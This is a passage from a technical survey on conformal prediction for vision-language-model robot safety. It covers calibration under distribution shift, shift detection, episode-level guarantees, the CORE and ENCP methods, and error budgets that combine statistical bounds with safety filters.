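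Even adding answers to the list in the prompt can break the bound. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, studied VLMs that match images to text labels. They calibrated with 250 labels and then added 750 more, none of them correct for the test images. Coverage fell from 90 percent to between 78 and 80 percent when the score was one minus the confidence, because the new labels lowered the correct label's probability. Coverage fell by at most 3.7 points when the score was the sum of the confidences from the top answer down to the correct one.

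The last two causes in the table recur in every episode. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how a robot can invalidate its own calibration. A developer records how people move around a robot that has no safety margin, and uses the recordings to compute one. With the margin, the robot moves differently, so people react differently, and the recordings no longer represent their behavior. The drone that hit the corners of obstacles in Feldman and colleagues' simulation had a similar problem, because the learned keep-out region had changed the drone's path.

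### An example of lost coverage

Suppose that 90 of the kitchen robot's 100 calibration scenes show the counter by day and 10 in the evening. With the resulting threshold, the prediction set contains the right answer in 94 percent of daytime scenes and 54 percent of evening scenes. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 54, or 90 percent. Then the owners' work schedule changes and they cook later, so half of all scenes are evening scenes. Coverage falls to 0.5 × 94 + 0.5 × 54, or 74 percent, although neither the VLM nor the threshold has changed.

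The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each time of day. Ten evening scenes are just enough for α = 0.1, and if coverage is 90 percent in both groups, it is 90 percent overall for any mix of the two. For the same reason, a threshold calibrated only on hazards still works when hazards become more common, as long as the hazardous scenes look the same.

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) uses groups to avoid collecting data at every new site. Its method predicts a robot's next position and sets a threshold for each combination of speed, command and camera view, using data from places that look similar. The method could then predict larger errors for a vehicle on an icy road it has never driven on, but only if the vehicle has driven on ice somewhere before.

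### Weighting the calibration scenes

Groups are impractical when the change is gradual or involves many features at once. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, instead give each calibration scene a weight. Covariate shift means that some inputs become more or less common, while the distribution of right answers for any given input stays the same. If p(x) is the probability density of scene x in calibration and q(x) its density in deployment, the weight is

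w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

For a new scene x, the threshold is the smallest q̂ that satisfies

Σ w(xᵢ) over all calibration scenes with score at most q̂ ≥ (1 − α) × (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule. With exact weights, coverage in deployment is again at least 1 − α.

In the kitchen, each evening scene gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each daytime scene gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The threshold now depends heavily on ten scenes, so it is less stable. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of scenes is

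(Σ w)²/Σ w²,

which gives 36 instead of 100. A new evening scene also carries 5/105 of the total weight, or 4.8 percent. For any α below that, the threshold is infinite and the robot keeps every answer. If the calibration set contained no evening scenes at all, no weights could repair it.

Developers rarely know the exact weights, but they can estimate them without labelling any hazards by training a classifier to distinguish deployment images from calibration images. If the classifier gives a probability c that an image comes from deployment, the image's estimated weight is proportional to c/(1 − c). Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on noise measurements from aircraft wings, where an artificial shift had reduced coverage from 90 to 82.2 percent. Estimated weights raised it to 91.0 percent.

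Each of those cases had only five input variables, whereas a camera image has thousands of pixels. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes computing such ratios in high-dimensional spaces as difficult and a major obstacle to using these methods. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way around this when the change has a simple cause. If only the time of day has changed, and evening scenes look the same as before, the developer can compute the weights from the time alone.

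Errors in the weights reduce coverage by a limited amount. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂),

where Q is the true deployment distribution and Q̂ is the one that the estimated weights imply.

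One test of this used 192 recorded movements of real Franka arms, resampled so that calibration favoured small movements and deployment favoured large ones, as might happen when a robot gets a new controller. The model being tested predicts the next camera image as a list of features. The table shows coverage in percent for a 90 percent target.

| Distance between calibration and deployment | No weights | Estimated weights | Estimated weights, capped at 5 | Effective number of cases out of 500 |
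|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 81.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0 | 91.8 | 90.8 | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0 | 90.9 | 83.8 | 73 |

Capping large weights makes the threshold more stable, but it reduced coverage by seven points under the strongest shift. The test also favoured weighting, because the shift depended on a single known number, the size of the movement, and the classifier had exactly the right mathematical form. A shift from one kitchen to another cannot be described by a single known number.

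Guarantees for one particular calibration set can require even more calibration data. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one rare kind of input becomes 21 times as common while everything else stays almost the same. Bounds that scale with the largest weight are then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller.

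### Limiting the loss when the shift is unknown

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss without assuming any particular kind of shift. The developer chooses weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, usually larger for recent scenes, and the new scene gets a weight of 1. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ/(1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the distribution of the sequence of scenes and the distribution of the same sequence with scene i and the new scene swapped. If the scenes are independent, dᵢ is at most 2tᵢ − tᵢ², where tᵢ is the total-variation distance between the distributions of scene i and the new scene.

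For the kitchen with more evening scenes, t is 0.4 and d is at most 0.64. With equal weights, the guaranteed coverage is only 27 percent, although the actual coverage is 74 percent. Mittal and Gupta's bound guarantees 50 percent because it also uses the fact that all the calibration scenes come from one distribution.

The bound of Barber and colleagues is more useful for slow drift. Suppose a household changes so gradually that each new scene adds 0.001 to the distance. With 1,000 calibration scenes and equal weights, the bound implies that coverage can fall by up to 67 percentage points. If each scene gets 5 percent less weight than the one after it, the loss is less than 4 points. But the threshold then depends mostly on the last few dozen scenes, the smallest usable α is about 5 percent, and the developer must keep labelling new scenes.

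These fixed weights do not reduce coverage if there is no drift, whereas weights estimated from the data lose their guarantee if the estimate is wrong. The bound also holds when the distances compare only the nonconformity scores instead of the full images, so new wallpaper does not weaken it if the VLM's confidences stay the same. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to average losses, such as the share of a hazard that a keep-out region leaves uncovered.

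### Thresholds for every shift within a stated distance

A developer can also raise the threshold in advance. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, construct prediction sets that keep their coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. For a total-variation distance of at most ε, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives a simple formula. A threshold with coverage β on the calibration distribution has coverage of at least

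max(0, β − ε)

after the shift. The developer therefore calibrates for 1 − α + ε instead of 1 − α.

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the robot needs the threshold for 95 percent coverage, and the laptop's prediction set gains "slow down near it". If ε is 0.1 or more, the robot must keep every answer in every scene. The change in the owners' cooking times reduced coverage by 16 points, so ε must be at least 0.16, which is too large for this method.

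Total variation suits a shift in which a few scenes change completely. If every scene changes a little, so that no score rises by more than r, the developer can add r to the threshold. For example, if dimmer light lowers the confidence in each right answer by at most 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.82 to 0.87, and the laptop's prediction set stays the same.

The bound still requires a value for ε or r. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) estimate r for a simulated vehicle that meets two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. They train a generative model to produce artificial nonconformity scores that match something the vehicle can observe, here the obstacles' sideways speed. They set the threshold using these scores and a correction for the remaining difference between artificial and real scores.

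With this correction, the vehicle kept its 90 percent coverage target and almost never collided in ten shifted environments. With a fixed threshold from the original environment, it often collided if it planned only once. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when coverage fell, because the vehicle could react to what it saw. Estimating r required some real data from the new environment or from similar ones. Each planning step took up to half a second.

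Using a single distance to measure how far deployment differs from calibration can make the robot needlessly cautious if only the inputs have changed. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) therefore treats changes in the inputs separately from changes in the right answer for a given input.

### Correcting for the robot's own behaviour

For shifts that a robot causes itself, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) adds a correction each time the controller changes. If q is the safety margin calibrated with the old controller, the margin for the new one is

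q + β × (largest difference between the old and new commands),

where β limits how strongly the surroundings react. If the old margin was 6 centimetres and the change of controller can add at most 2 centimetres of error, the robot uses 8 until it has collected new data. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same idea to controllers based on control barrier functions, and *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) to teams of robots whose margins affect one another. *Who Moved My Distribution?* looks for a margin that no longer changes the data once the robot uses it.

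These corrections need a known value for β, which is plausible for a pedestrian who steps aside by a few centimetres but much less so for a VLM. A VLM may recognise the laptop from one angle and mistake it for a tray from another, so a small change in the route can change the score a lot.

### Average coverage can hide a category that fails completely

In their main test, Sharma and Dutta calibrated three VLMs (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) on ordinary photos from 1,000 categories, then tested them on drawings from the same categories. With a 90 percent target, average coverage fell only to about 86 percent for each model. But in the worst category, the prediction sets never contained the right label. Between 10 and 12 percent of categories had coverage below 70 percent. With 50 drawings per category, this would almost never happen by chance if coverage were 90 percent in every category.

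The table shows what several repairs achieved for CLIP.

| Method | Average coverage | Worst category | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from photos | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One threshold per category, from photos | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Scores realigned using unlabelled drawings | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| One threshold per category, from labelled drawings | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Raising the coverage target helped the worst category less than labelling drawings did. With a 99.9 percent target, the worst category reached 31 percent coverage, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. Labelling 15 drawings in every category, or 15,000 in total, raised the worst category's coverage to only 50 to 55 percent. Larger models recognised more drawings, but the share of categories with coverage below 70 percent stayed between 10 and 13 percent.

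The developer could not have predicted these failures from the photos, because how well a model recognised a category in photos was almost unrelated to its coverage in drawings. The categories that failed were mostly those the model could no longer recognise in drawings, and measuring that recognition requires labelled drawings.

Drawings are an extreme change, and these models are much smaller than the VLMs that list hazards for robots, so the size of the effect may differ on a robot. But milder changes also reduced coverage. As noise, blur and compression in ordinary photos increased from the lowest to the highest level, SigLIP's average coverage fell from 88.5 to 70.0 percent and CLIP's from 90.5 to 86.6 percent. A dirty lens could cause a similar problem for a robot. Acceptable average coverage in a new building is therefore weak evidence that the robot still recognises every type of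 hazard there.

Calibrating on harder scenes than the robot will meet gives some protection. Thresholds calibrated on the drawings covered about 93 percent of the photos. But the developer has to guess correctly which scenes are harder, and this protection also holds only on average.

### Why missions failed less often than maps

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested their semantic-map planner under shift in a complete robot system, though only in simulation. They calibrated it in environments with nine trees in fixed rows at midday, then tested it with one to ten randomly placed trees at dawn or dusk. The target was still 90 percent.

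| | Like calibration | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Every true label in its prediction set | 90.2% | 80.3% |
| Missions completed safely | 96.7% | 93.4% |

Mission success fell less because many labelling errors in the map did not cause missions to fail, as in the planner's earlier tests.

The percentages correspond to 61 environments in each test. After the shift, wrong maps doubled from 6 to 12 and failed missions from 2 to 4. If every failure came from a wrong map, as the planner's proof implies, a third of the wrong maps led to failure in each test, so the planner was no better at tolerating errors after the shift. With so few failures, these changes could be due to chance.

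The 93.4 percent is still above the target, but that is not guaranteed in another new environment. If more people stood behind trees close to the robot's route, a larger share of the wrong maps would matter. The researchers observed that the number and position of the trees had more effect than the light, which suggests prioritizing new layouts when collecting more calibration data.

### Detecting a shift during operation

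A robot can test for a shift while it works by computing a conformal p-value for each new scene:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score)/(n + 1).

Without a shift, at most about one scene in ten has a p-value below 0.1. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, feeds these values into a running sum known as CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 1[pₜ < α] − α).

The bracket equals 1 if the p-value is below α and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, each p-value below 0.1 adds 0.9 to the sum, and every other p-value subtracts 0.1. The robot raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h.

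Suppose a shift increases the share of small p-values from 10 to 30 percent. With h = 3, the alarm comes after about 15 queries, but without a shift, false alarms would still come every 110 to 170 queries on average if the queries are independent. With h = 10, false alarms are more than 1,100 queries apart, but detecting the shift takes about 50 queries. Correlated frames make false alarms more frequent, because one odd scene produces many small p-values in a row.

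The monitor can't compute the right answer's score during operation, because nobody has labelled the scene. It has to use a substitute, such as one minus the VLM's highest confidence, which can't detect when the VLM has become confidently wrong. Gupta's monitor uses the robot's motor commands, which have the same limitation. In simulated tests of three robot models, speed-limit violations predicted failure no better than chance for two of them, with AUCs of 0.52 and 0.41. Many of the failed movements looked physically normal. How often the robot reversed direction predicted failure better, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.93, but that check would also miss a smooth movement towards the wrong object.

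The alarm is also slow to respond when a shift affects only rare hazards. If 5 percent of scenes contain a hazard and every one of them starts to produce a small p-value, the overall share of small p-values rises by at most 5 points. With h = 3, the alarm then takes about 50 queries on average to go off, by which time the robot has met two or three hazards. The alarm can also go off when coverage is unaffected, for example because of a new tablecloth.

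After an alarm, the robot can fall back on a default clearance from every object or ask a person, while the developer labels new scenes. Some methods adjust the threshold online instead, but they also need feedback on which answers were right.

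## How does an error rate per query become a probability of safety for a whole episode?

A robot may query its VLM many times while it carries a glass across the kitchen, because its view changes and people move things around. Suppose it makes 20 queries in an episode, and each has a 5 percent chance of missing a constraint. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

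The chance of at least one miss in an episode is 5 percent if the misses always occur together, and 100 percent if every episode has exactly one miss.

In all these cases, the union bound holds: the probability of at least one miss in an episode is at most the sum of the miss probabilities for the individual queries. For 20 queries with a 5 percent error rate each, that sum is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the bound gives no information. Lowering the bound to 5 percent per episode requires an error rate of 0.05/20, or 0.25 percent, per query. By the formula for the smallest useful calibration set, calibration at that rate needs at least 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 labelled cases. For an episode with 100 queries, the minimum is 1,999.

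*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a robot that balances on a ball and predicts where nearby obstacles will move. Its conformal margins hold for each future time step separately. A guarantee for all N steps together requires an error rate of α/N per step, which makes the margins wider.

The 399 cases should also come from different episodes, not from consecutive frames of one video. Farooq and colleagues compared their models recording by recording, so their 34,912 camera frames count as only 25 cases.

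### Misses that last for many frames

A hazard that is hard to see in one frame tends to stay hard to see in later frames. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for automated driving, contrasts two reasons why a car might repeatedly misjudge an oncoming vehicle's position. Errors caused by rain can count as independent from frame to frame, but a reflective car body causes the same problem in every frame. In the kitchen, a closed laptop that looks like a tray also causes the same problem in every frame.

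This persistence can help or hurt, depending on how the robot combines its answers. The table compares two invented models with almost the same error rate per query. The first has an independent 5 percent chance of missing a hazard each time it is queried. The second never recognises 4 percent of hazards and misses each of the others 1 percent of the time.

| Event | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
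|---|---|---|
| At least one miss in 20 queries about a hazard | 64% | 21% |
| Three misses in three queries | 0.01% | 4% |

The first row applies when one wrong answer is enough to cause harm, and persistence is then an advantage. Persistence becomes a serious problem in the second row, where the robot keeps enforcing a constraint once any query has named it. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves a general version of this contrast. It also reports how errors correlate between two stages of a system that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. The correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.78 and came from inputs that were hard at both stages, not from using the same language model twice. Using a different model for the second query may therefore help less than moving the camera.

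In simulations of a car following traffic, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate for the vehicle ahead above about 75 percent did not further reduce collisions. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

Keeping every constraint that any query names also has a price, because false alarms then add up over queries as well as over objects.

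### Scoring an episode by its worst query

A developer can avoid the union bound by treating the whole episode as one case, as Sundarsingh and colleagues did with whole environments. For an episode with T queries, the nonconformity score is the worst score that any correct answer received:

S = max s(xₜ, yₜ), taken over t = 1, …, T.

Here yₜ is the correct answer to query t. The developer computes S for each of n labelled episodes and sets the threshold q̂ to the k-th smallest value, where k comes from the usual formula. The robot then applies q̂ to every query of a new episode.

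The prediction sets contain the correct answer to every query exactly when the largest score is at most q̂. If the episodes are exchangeable, their worst scores are exchangeable too, so the rank argument applies unchanged:

P(every set in the episode contains its correct answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The queries within an episode may depend on one another in any way, and episodes may differ in length. A 5 percent target requires at least 19 labelled episodes. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) proves both this result and the union-bound version for software that tracks a moving object.

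The two approaches need about the same minimum number of labels. The union bound needs one randomly chosen query from each of 399 episodes, and the worst-score method needs all 20 queries from each of 19 episodes, or 380 labels. But recording 19 episodes is much less work than recording 399. The worst-score method can also use a less strict threshold than the union bound when misses persist within an episode, because an episode with ten failed queries counts as one error, just like an episode with one. If misses are independent, the two thresholds are about equally strict.

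Ren and colleagues introduced this idea for their planner KnowNo, where an episode's score depends on the lowest confidence the language model gave to a correct step. Comparing each step with q̂ as it arrives gives the same sets as comparing the complete sequence, so the robot doesn't need to see the whole episode in advance. Yuan and colleagues calibrate their VLM in the same way. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) calibrates position errors jointly over objects and times.

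The method makes labelling slower and prediction sets larger. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours to label 400 multi-step episodes, compared with an hour and a half for 400 single steps. With only 19 episodes, one odd score out of 380 can determine the threshold. Longer episodes tend to have higher worst scores, so a threshold from one-minute tasks doesn't cover an hour of cleaning.

Larger sets of constraints also make the robot take wider detours, which change the camera's images and bring back the problem of the robot invalidating its own calibration. KnowNo avoids this because a person picks the right action however many options the set contains.

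If the robot keeps each constraint once found, it doesn't need every answer to be right, as long as at least one query detects each hazard before the robot reaches it. The developer can then score each hazard by its lowest score among the queries made before the robot gets there, and score the episode by the highest of these values. The same proof bounds the chance that any hazard goes undetected until it is too late. This threshold is never stricter than the one that requires every answer to be right, and it can be much looser.

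### Choosing among many options

A bound that covers all queries in an episode at once also holds when the robot picks the option that looks best. If a kitchen robot compares 50 routes and takes the one with the fewest inferred constraints, it will tend to choose a route on which the VLM has missed a constraint. A separate bound on each query doesn't account for this selection.

Bray and Cheng (2026) use this property in *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* for robots made of wheeled modules that can split up or join together. After a 12-second test drive, the software predicts how well each possible new combination could move. An episode involves about 20 combinations and ten directions, so if each bound were right 90 percent of the time, at least one would almost certainly be wrong. Bray and Cheng therefore score each episode by its largest overestimate relative to the prediction's uncertainty.

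In simulation, 0.95 percent of 1,050 test episodes contained an unsafe decision, compared with the permitted 10 percent. The rate can fall this far below the limit partly because an overestimate is harmless unless it makes an incapable robot appear capable of the job.

### ENCP: a looser cut-off when the model is unsure

Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, combine worst-query scoring with a cut-off that depends on the model's confidence. Their simulated agents follow directions such as "enter the second door" through photographed buildings. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. ENCP, short for episode-normalized conformal prediction, divides the ordinary score by 2 − p_max, where p_max is the model's highest confidence at that step. An answer stays in the set if

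s(x, y) ≤ q̂ × (2 − p_max).

Suppose q̂ is 0.6. In the laptop scene the highest confidence was 0.55, so an answer's score may be up to 0.87, and the robot keeps answers with a confidence of at least 0.13. If the highest confidence were 0.95, the other answers would need at least 0.37, and none could reach it. The guarantee comes from using the worst score of each episode, and the division only changes which queries get larger sets.

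The researchers calibrated on buildings that the navigation models had seen in training and tested on new ones. The table shows results for a 90 percent target, with one minus the confidence as the basic score. R2R contains route descriptions, and in REVERIE the agent must find a distant object. Coverage here means the average share of steps whose prediction set contained the correct action.

| Model and task | Coverage, calibrated on single steps | Actions per set | Coverage, ENCP | Actions per set |
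|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, R2R | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| HAMT, R2R | 88.3% | 2.4 | 94.3% | 3.8 |
| DUET, REVERIE | 87.1% | 5.3 | 97.5% | 8.8 |
| HAMT, REVERIE | 92.9% | 4.3 | 99.0% | 5.3 |

Feliren and colleagues tested six combinations of model and task. With ordinary calibration, coverage per step fell short of the 90 percent target in five of them, while ENCP met the target in all six. But coverage per step is a weaker measure than the one ENCP guarantees. If a route has six steps and misses are independent, 96.5 percent coverage per step would leave 19 percent of routes with at least one miss. The researchers also measured how often ENCP covered every step of a route. When calibration and test routes came from the same buildings, the average was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In new buildings, it fell below the target in five of the six combinations.

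The comparison changes both the unit of calibration and the scaling of the scores, so it doesn't show how much the scaling contributes. Learning the scaling from data gave larger sets without consistently better coverage.

Larger sets lead to more questions. Without help, DUET reached its goal in 71.2 percent of R2R episodes. Asking for the correct action whenever the set held more than eight options raised success to 91.1 percent, with an ask rate of 32.3 percent. Asking whenever it held more than one option raised success to 98.8 percent and the ask rate to 68.7 percent. The simulated helper never made a mistake, and its help changed the agent's route, so the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to these runs.

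### CORE: from VLM answers to a bound on whole trips

ENCP bounds errors in the model's answers. CORE, which Ravichandran and colleagues presented in February 2026, aims to bound the chance that a moving robot ever enters an unsafe region. The robot has no map and no list of hazards, only general guidelines. A VLM looks at each camera image, explains briefly what is dangerous, and names safe and unsafe regions using four relations:

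- ON, for surfaces such as a floor or a sidewalk
- NEAR, for the space an obstacle occupies
- AROUND, for the vicinity of a hazard such as a wet-floor sign
- BETWEEN, for the gaps in a row of objects such as traffic cones

To ground these regions, a segmentation model finds the named objects in the image. The software widens the object's mask for AROUND and fills the gaps between objects for BETWEEN, then subtracts all unsafe pixels from the safe ones. It uses depth readings to transfer the pixels to a floor grid with 20-centimetre cells. It keeps a count of the safe and unsafe points in each cell, and treats the cell as safe if at least half of them are safe. The function h is the distance to the edge of the safe area, and a CBF filter uses it to correct the robot's commands.

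The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area, and on a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory. In half of the tasks, the planner was meant to steer the robot towards a violation, such as crossing a line of cones. The other tasks were harmless.

| System | Harmless tasks completed | Violations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| CORE, simulation | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
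| CORE given the correct constraints, simulation | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Constraints written before the trip, simulation | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only, simulation | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| CORE, Spot | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Obstacle avoidance only, Spot | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Two of CORE's three failures in simulation came from the VLM and one came from grounding. In both VLM failures, the model missed a constraint at a critical moment and identified it too late. On the Spot, one failure came from the VLM being too cautious and three came from grounding. The filter caused none of the failures in either setting.

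To choose a VLM, the researchers compared five open-weight models on 100 images from their test environments. They also removed parts of the best model's prompt.

| Model | Safe regions correct | Unsafe regions correct | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 91% | 85% | 4.1 s |
| Gemma 3 27B, no rules for using the relations | 90% | 80% | 4.1 s |
| Gemma 3 27B, no written explanation | 61% | 77% | 2.8 s |
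| Gemma 3 12B | 83% | 67% | 2.2 s |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 77% | 73% | 26.6 s |
| Llava 34B | 49% | 56% | 6.0 s |
| Llava 13B | 0% | 0% | 2.7 s |

Llava 13B never produced output in the required format. At CORE's top speed of 0.35 metres per second, the robot travels 1.4 metres while Gemma 3 27B answers and 9.3 metres while Qwen3-VL does. These are compressed versions of models that newer ones now outperform, but a robot with limited computing power still faces the same choice between speed and accuracy.

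### How CORE's theorem works

Let r be the distance to the nearest unsafe region that the robot has not detected. The theorem tracks the quantity

D = c/(r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants. D grows as the robot approaches an undetected hazard and reaches c/ℓ when the robot enters it. Each new image reveals a hazard at distance r with probability m(r), so looking more often lowers the expected value of D.

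The proof relies on Ville's inequality, which applies to nonnegative quantities that never rise on average, whatever has happened so far. If such a quantity starts at X, the chance that it ever reaches X/a is at most a. For example, a gambler who starts with 10 euros and plays only fair games has at most a 10 percent chance of ever holding 100. Unlike the union bound, this limit doesn't grow with the number of steps.

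Let δ be the permitted chance of ever entering an unsafe region, and let γ be the part of δ reserved for surroundings in which the VLM detects hazards less often than m(r) implies. If the robot looks often enough to keep the expected value of D at or below (δ − γ) × c/ℓ, and D meets the condition of Ville's inequality, then the chance that D ever reaches c/ℓ is at most δ − γ. Adding the reserved γ brings the total to at most δ.

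The researchers calculated a certificate for δ = 0.1, which means that 90 percent of trips are safe. They replaced the measured detection rate of 85 percent with a cautious 75 percent and assumed that the robot gets three looks at a hazard during a four-metre approach. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the hazard all three times is 0.25³, or 1.6 percent.

### Does the 90 percent certificate hold?

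The largest uncertainty is whether the VLM keeps missing the same hazards. Ravichandran and colleagues reserve a third of the permitted risk for the worst surroundings in the main text, but they calculate the certificate with γ = 0 in the appendix, which they acknowledge is not conservative. If the VLM always missed the same quarter of hazards, looking again wouldn't help, and the certificate would fall to 75 percent. With an overall detection rate of 75 percent, the 10 percent limit on failures holds only if the VLM permanently misses fewer than about 9.5 percent of hazards. Measuring that share requires repeated views of the same hazards, which an average over 100 images doesn't provide.

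The calculation also overestimates the number of looks. It assumes about 3 seconds per answer, but the VLM took 4.4 seconds on average in the complete system. That leaves time for only two looks in four metres and raises the chance of overlooking a hazard to 6.3 percent, which is still below the limit. CORE uses only depth readings between 3 and 7 metres, so the robot has four metres of usable range for a sign that is visible from 7 metres away. If a sign appears around a corner at 4 metres, the robot gets only one look and has a 25 percent chance of missing it.

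Under the theorem, one detection is enough, but the floor grid uses a majority vote. If each look adds the same number of points to a cell, and a look that misses the wet-floor sign marks the surrounding floor as safe, the robot must detect the sign in at least two of three looks. The chance that it fails to do so is 15.6 percent at a detection rate of 75 percent, and 6.1 percent at 85 percent. Closer images may add more points to each cell, so a late detection can outvote earlier misses.

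Ville's inequality bounds the risk over the whole trip only if D, besides having a low expected value at each moment, does not rise on average after it has fallen. Suppose a robot meets a series of new hazards and overlooks each with a probability of 1.6 percent. The risk is low at every moment, but the chance of at least one violation exceeds 10 percent by the seventh hazard. The certificate's calculation covers a straight approach to a single hazard, so a developer would have to add up the risks for a trip past many hazards.

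In simulation, CORE prevented violations in 28 of 30 runs, or about 93 percent, which Ravichandran and colleagues regard as support for the certificate. At 95 percent confidence, this result is compatible with a true rate as low as 78 percent, and the runs cover only six tasks, repeated five times each. On the Spot robot, CORE prevented 87 percent of violations, and most of its failures came from grounding, which the certificate's detection rate doesn't cover. The results therefore don't contradict the certificate, but they are too few to confirm it.

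### Per query, per episode or on average over time

"95 percent coverage" can mean any of three guarantees. The table shows what each would allow over 50 episodes of 20 queries each.

| Promise | What it limits to 5 percent | Episodes with a miss, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Per query | The chance that a new query misses | Up to 50 |
| Per episode | The chance that a new episode contains any miss | 2.5 on average |
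| Long-run average | The share of all queries that miss, over a long time | Up to 50 |

Under the first and third promises, 5 percent of the 1,000 queries can be misses. That is 50 misses, so each of the 50 episodes can contain one.

A guarantee on long-run average coverage can hold without exchangeability, unlike a per-query guarantee, but it doesn't limit the risk of the next query. A robot could miss every hazard during its first 50 queries in a new building and still reach a 95 percent average by covering the next 950. *CoSMO* (2026) provides this kind of long-run guarantee. Its four-legged robot reached a long-run coverage of 90.73 percent against a target of 90 percent, but that result doesn't show how many trips were free of misses.

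The owner of the laptop needs a guarantee for each whole episode, but the risk of a miss still accumulates over many episodes. With an error rate of 5 percent per episode and ten independent episodes a day, the chance of at least one miss in a day is 40 percent. To expect no more than one episode with a miss per year, the developer would need an error rate of at most 1 in 3,650 and at least 3,649 labelled episodes for calibration.

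## How does a statistical bound combine with the deterministic guarantee of a safety filter?

Whether water ends up on the laptop depends on both the VLM and the controller. Conformal prediction can bound how often the robot enforces the wrong region. The theorem behind a control barrier function (CBF) guarantees that the robot always stays in the enforced safe set if the theorem's conditions hold.

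Let S be the set of states that the filter treats as safe, and S* the set that really is safe. If S lies inside S* for the whole episode and the filter keeps the robot in S, the robot stays in S*. An unsafe episode therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail, and by the union bound

P(unsafe) ≤ P(S is not inside S*) + P(the robot leaves S).

The two failures can depend on each other in any way. Both probabilities must refer to whole episodes with the filter running, because the filter changes the robot's route and therefore the images the VLM receives.

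### A risk budget

A developer who wants at most 5 percent of episodes to be unsafe could divide the risk as follows.

| Stage | What must go right throughout the episode | Allowed failure rate | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The VLM names every hazard in time | 3% | 33 labelled episodes |
| Grounding | The region covers every named hazard | 1% | 99 labelled episodes |
| Enforcement | The filter keeps the robot out of the region | 1% | 299 test episodes without a failure |

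The first two minimums come from the formula for the smallest useful calibration set, and the third gives 95 percent confidence. The developer can calibrate grounding only on episodes in which extraction succeeded, because the budget already counts failed extractions as failures. The extraction entry could come from a bound like CORE's on the chance of entering an undetected hazard.

The first two guarantees in this table are averages over possible calibration sets, so they aren't quite the same kind as the third. If the developer uses the stricter kind for all three, and each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 15 percent.

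Testing the complete robot takes fewer episodes. If 59 independent episodes with labelled hazards produce no failures, the developer can claim a failure rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the developer would have to repeat the test after every change to the VLM, camera or controller, whereas a budget requires new evidence only for the stages that the change affects.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) compares such a budget with actual failures in a driving simulation. A car meets a person crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The car infers the person's type and destination from their movements, and a learned safety filter guards only against movements that fit the types the car has not ruled out. Inference fails if the person moves in a way the car has ruled out. Hu trained the simulated person to make the car fail, and it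 learned to move in ways that kept its type ambiguous.

| Inference | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 19,525 | 100 |
| Failed | 475 | 338 |

Adding the 475 inference failures to the 100 other unsafe runs gives a bound of 2.9 percent on the share of unsafe runs. The actual share was 2.2 percent, because 137 of the inference failures did not make the run unsafe. About three quarters of the unsafe runs involved failed inference, so improving the filter alone would have prevented at most a quarter of them.

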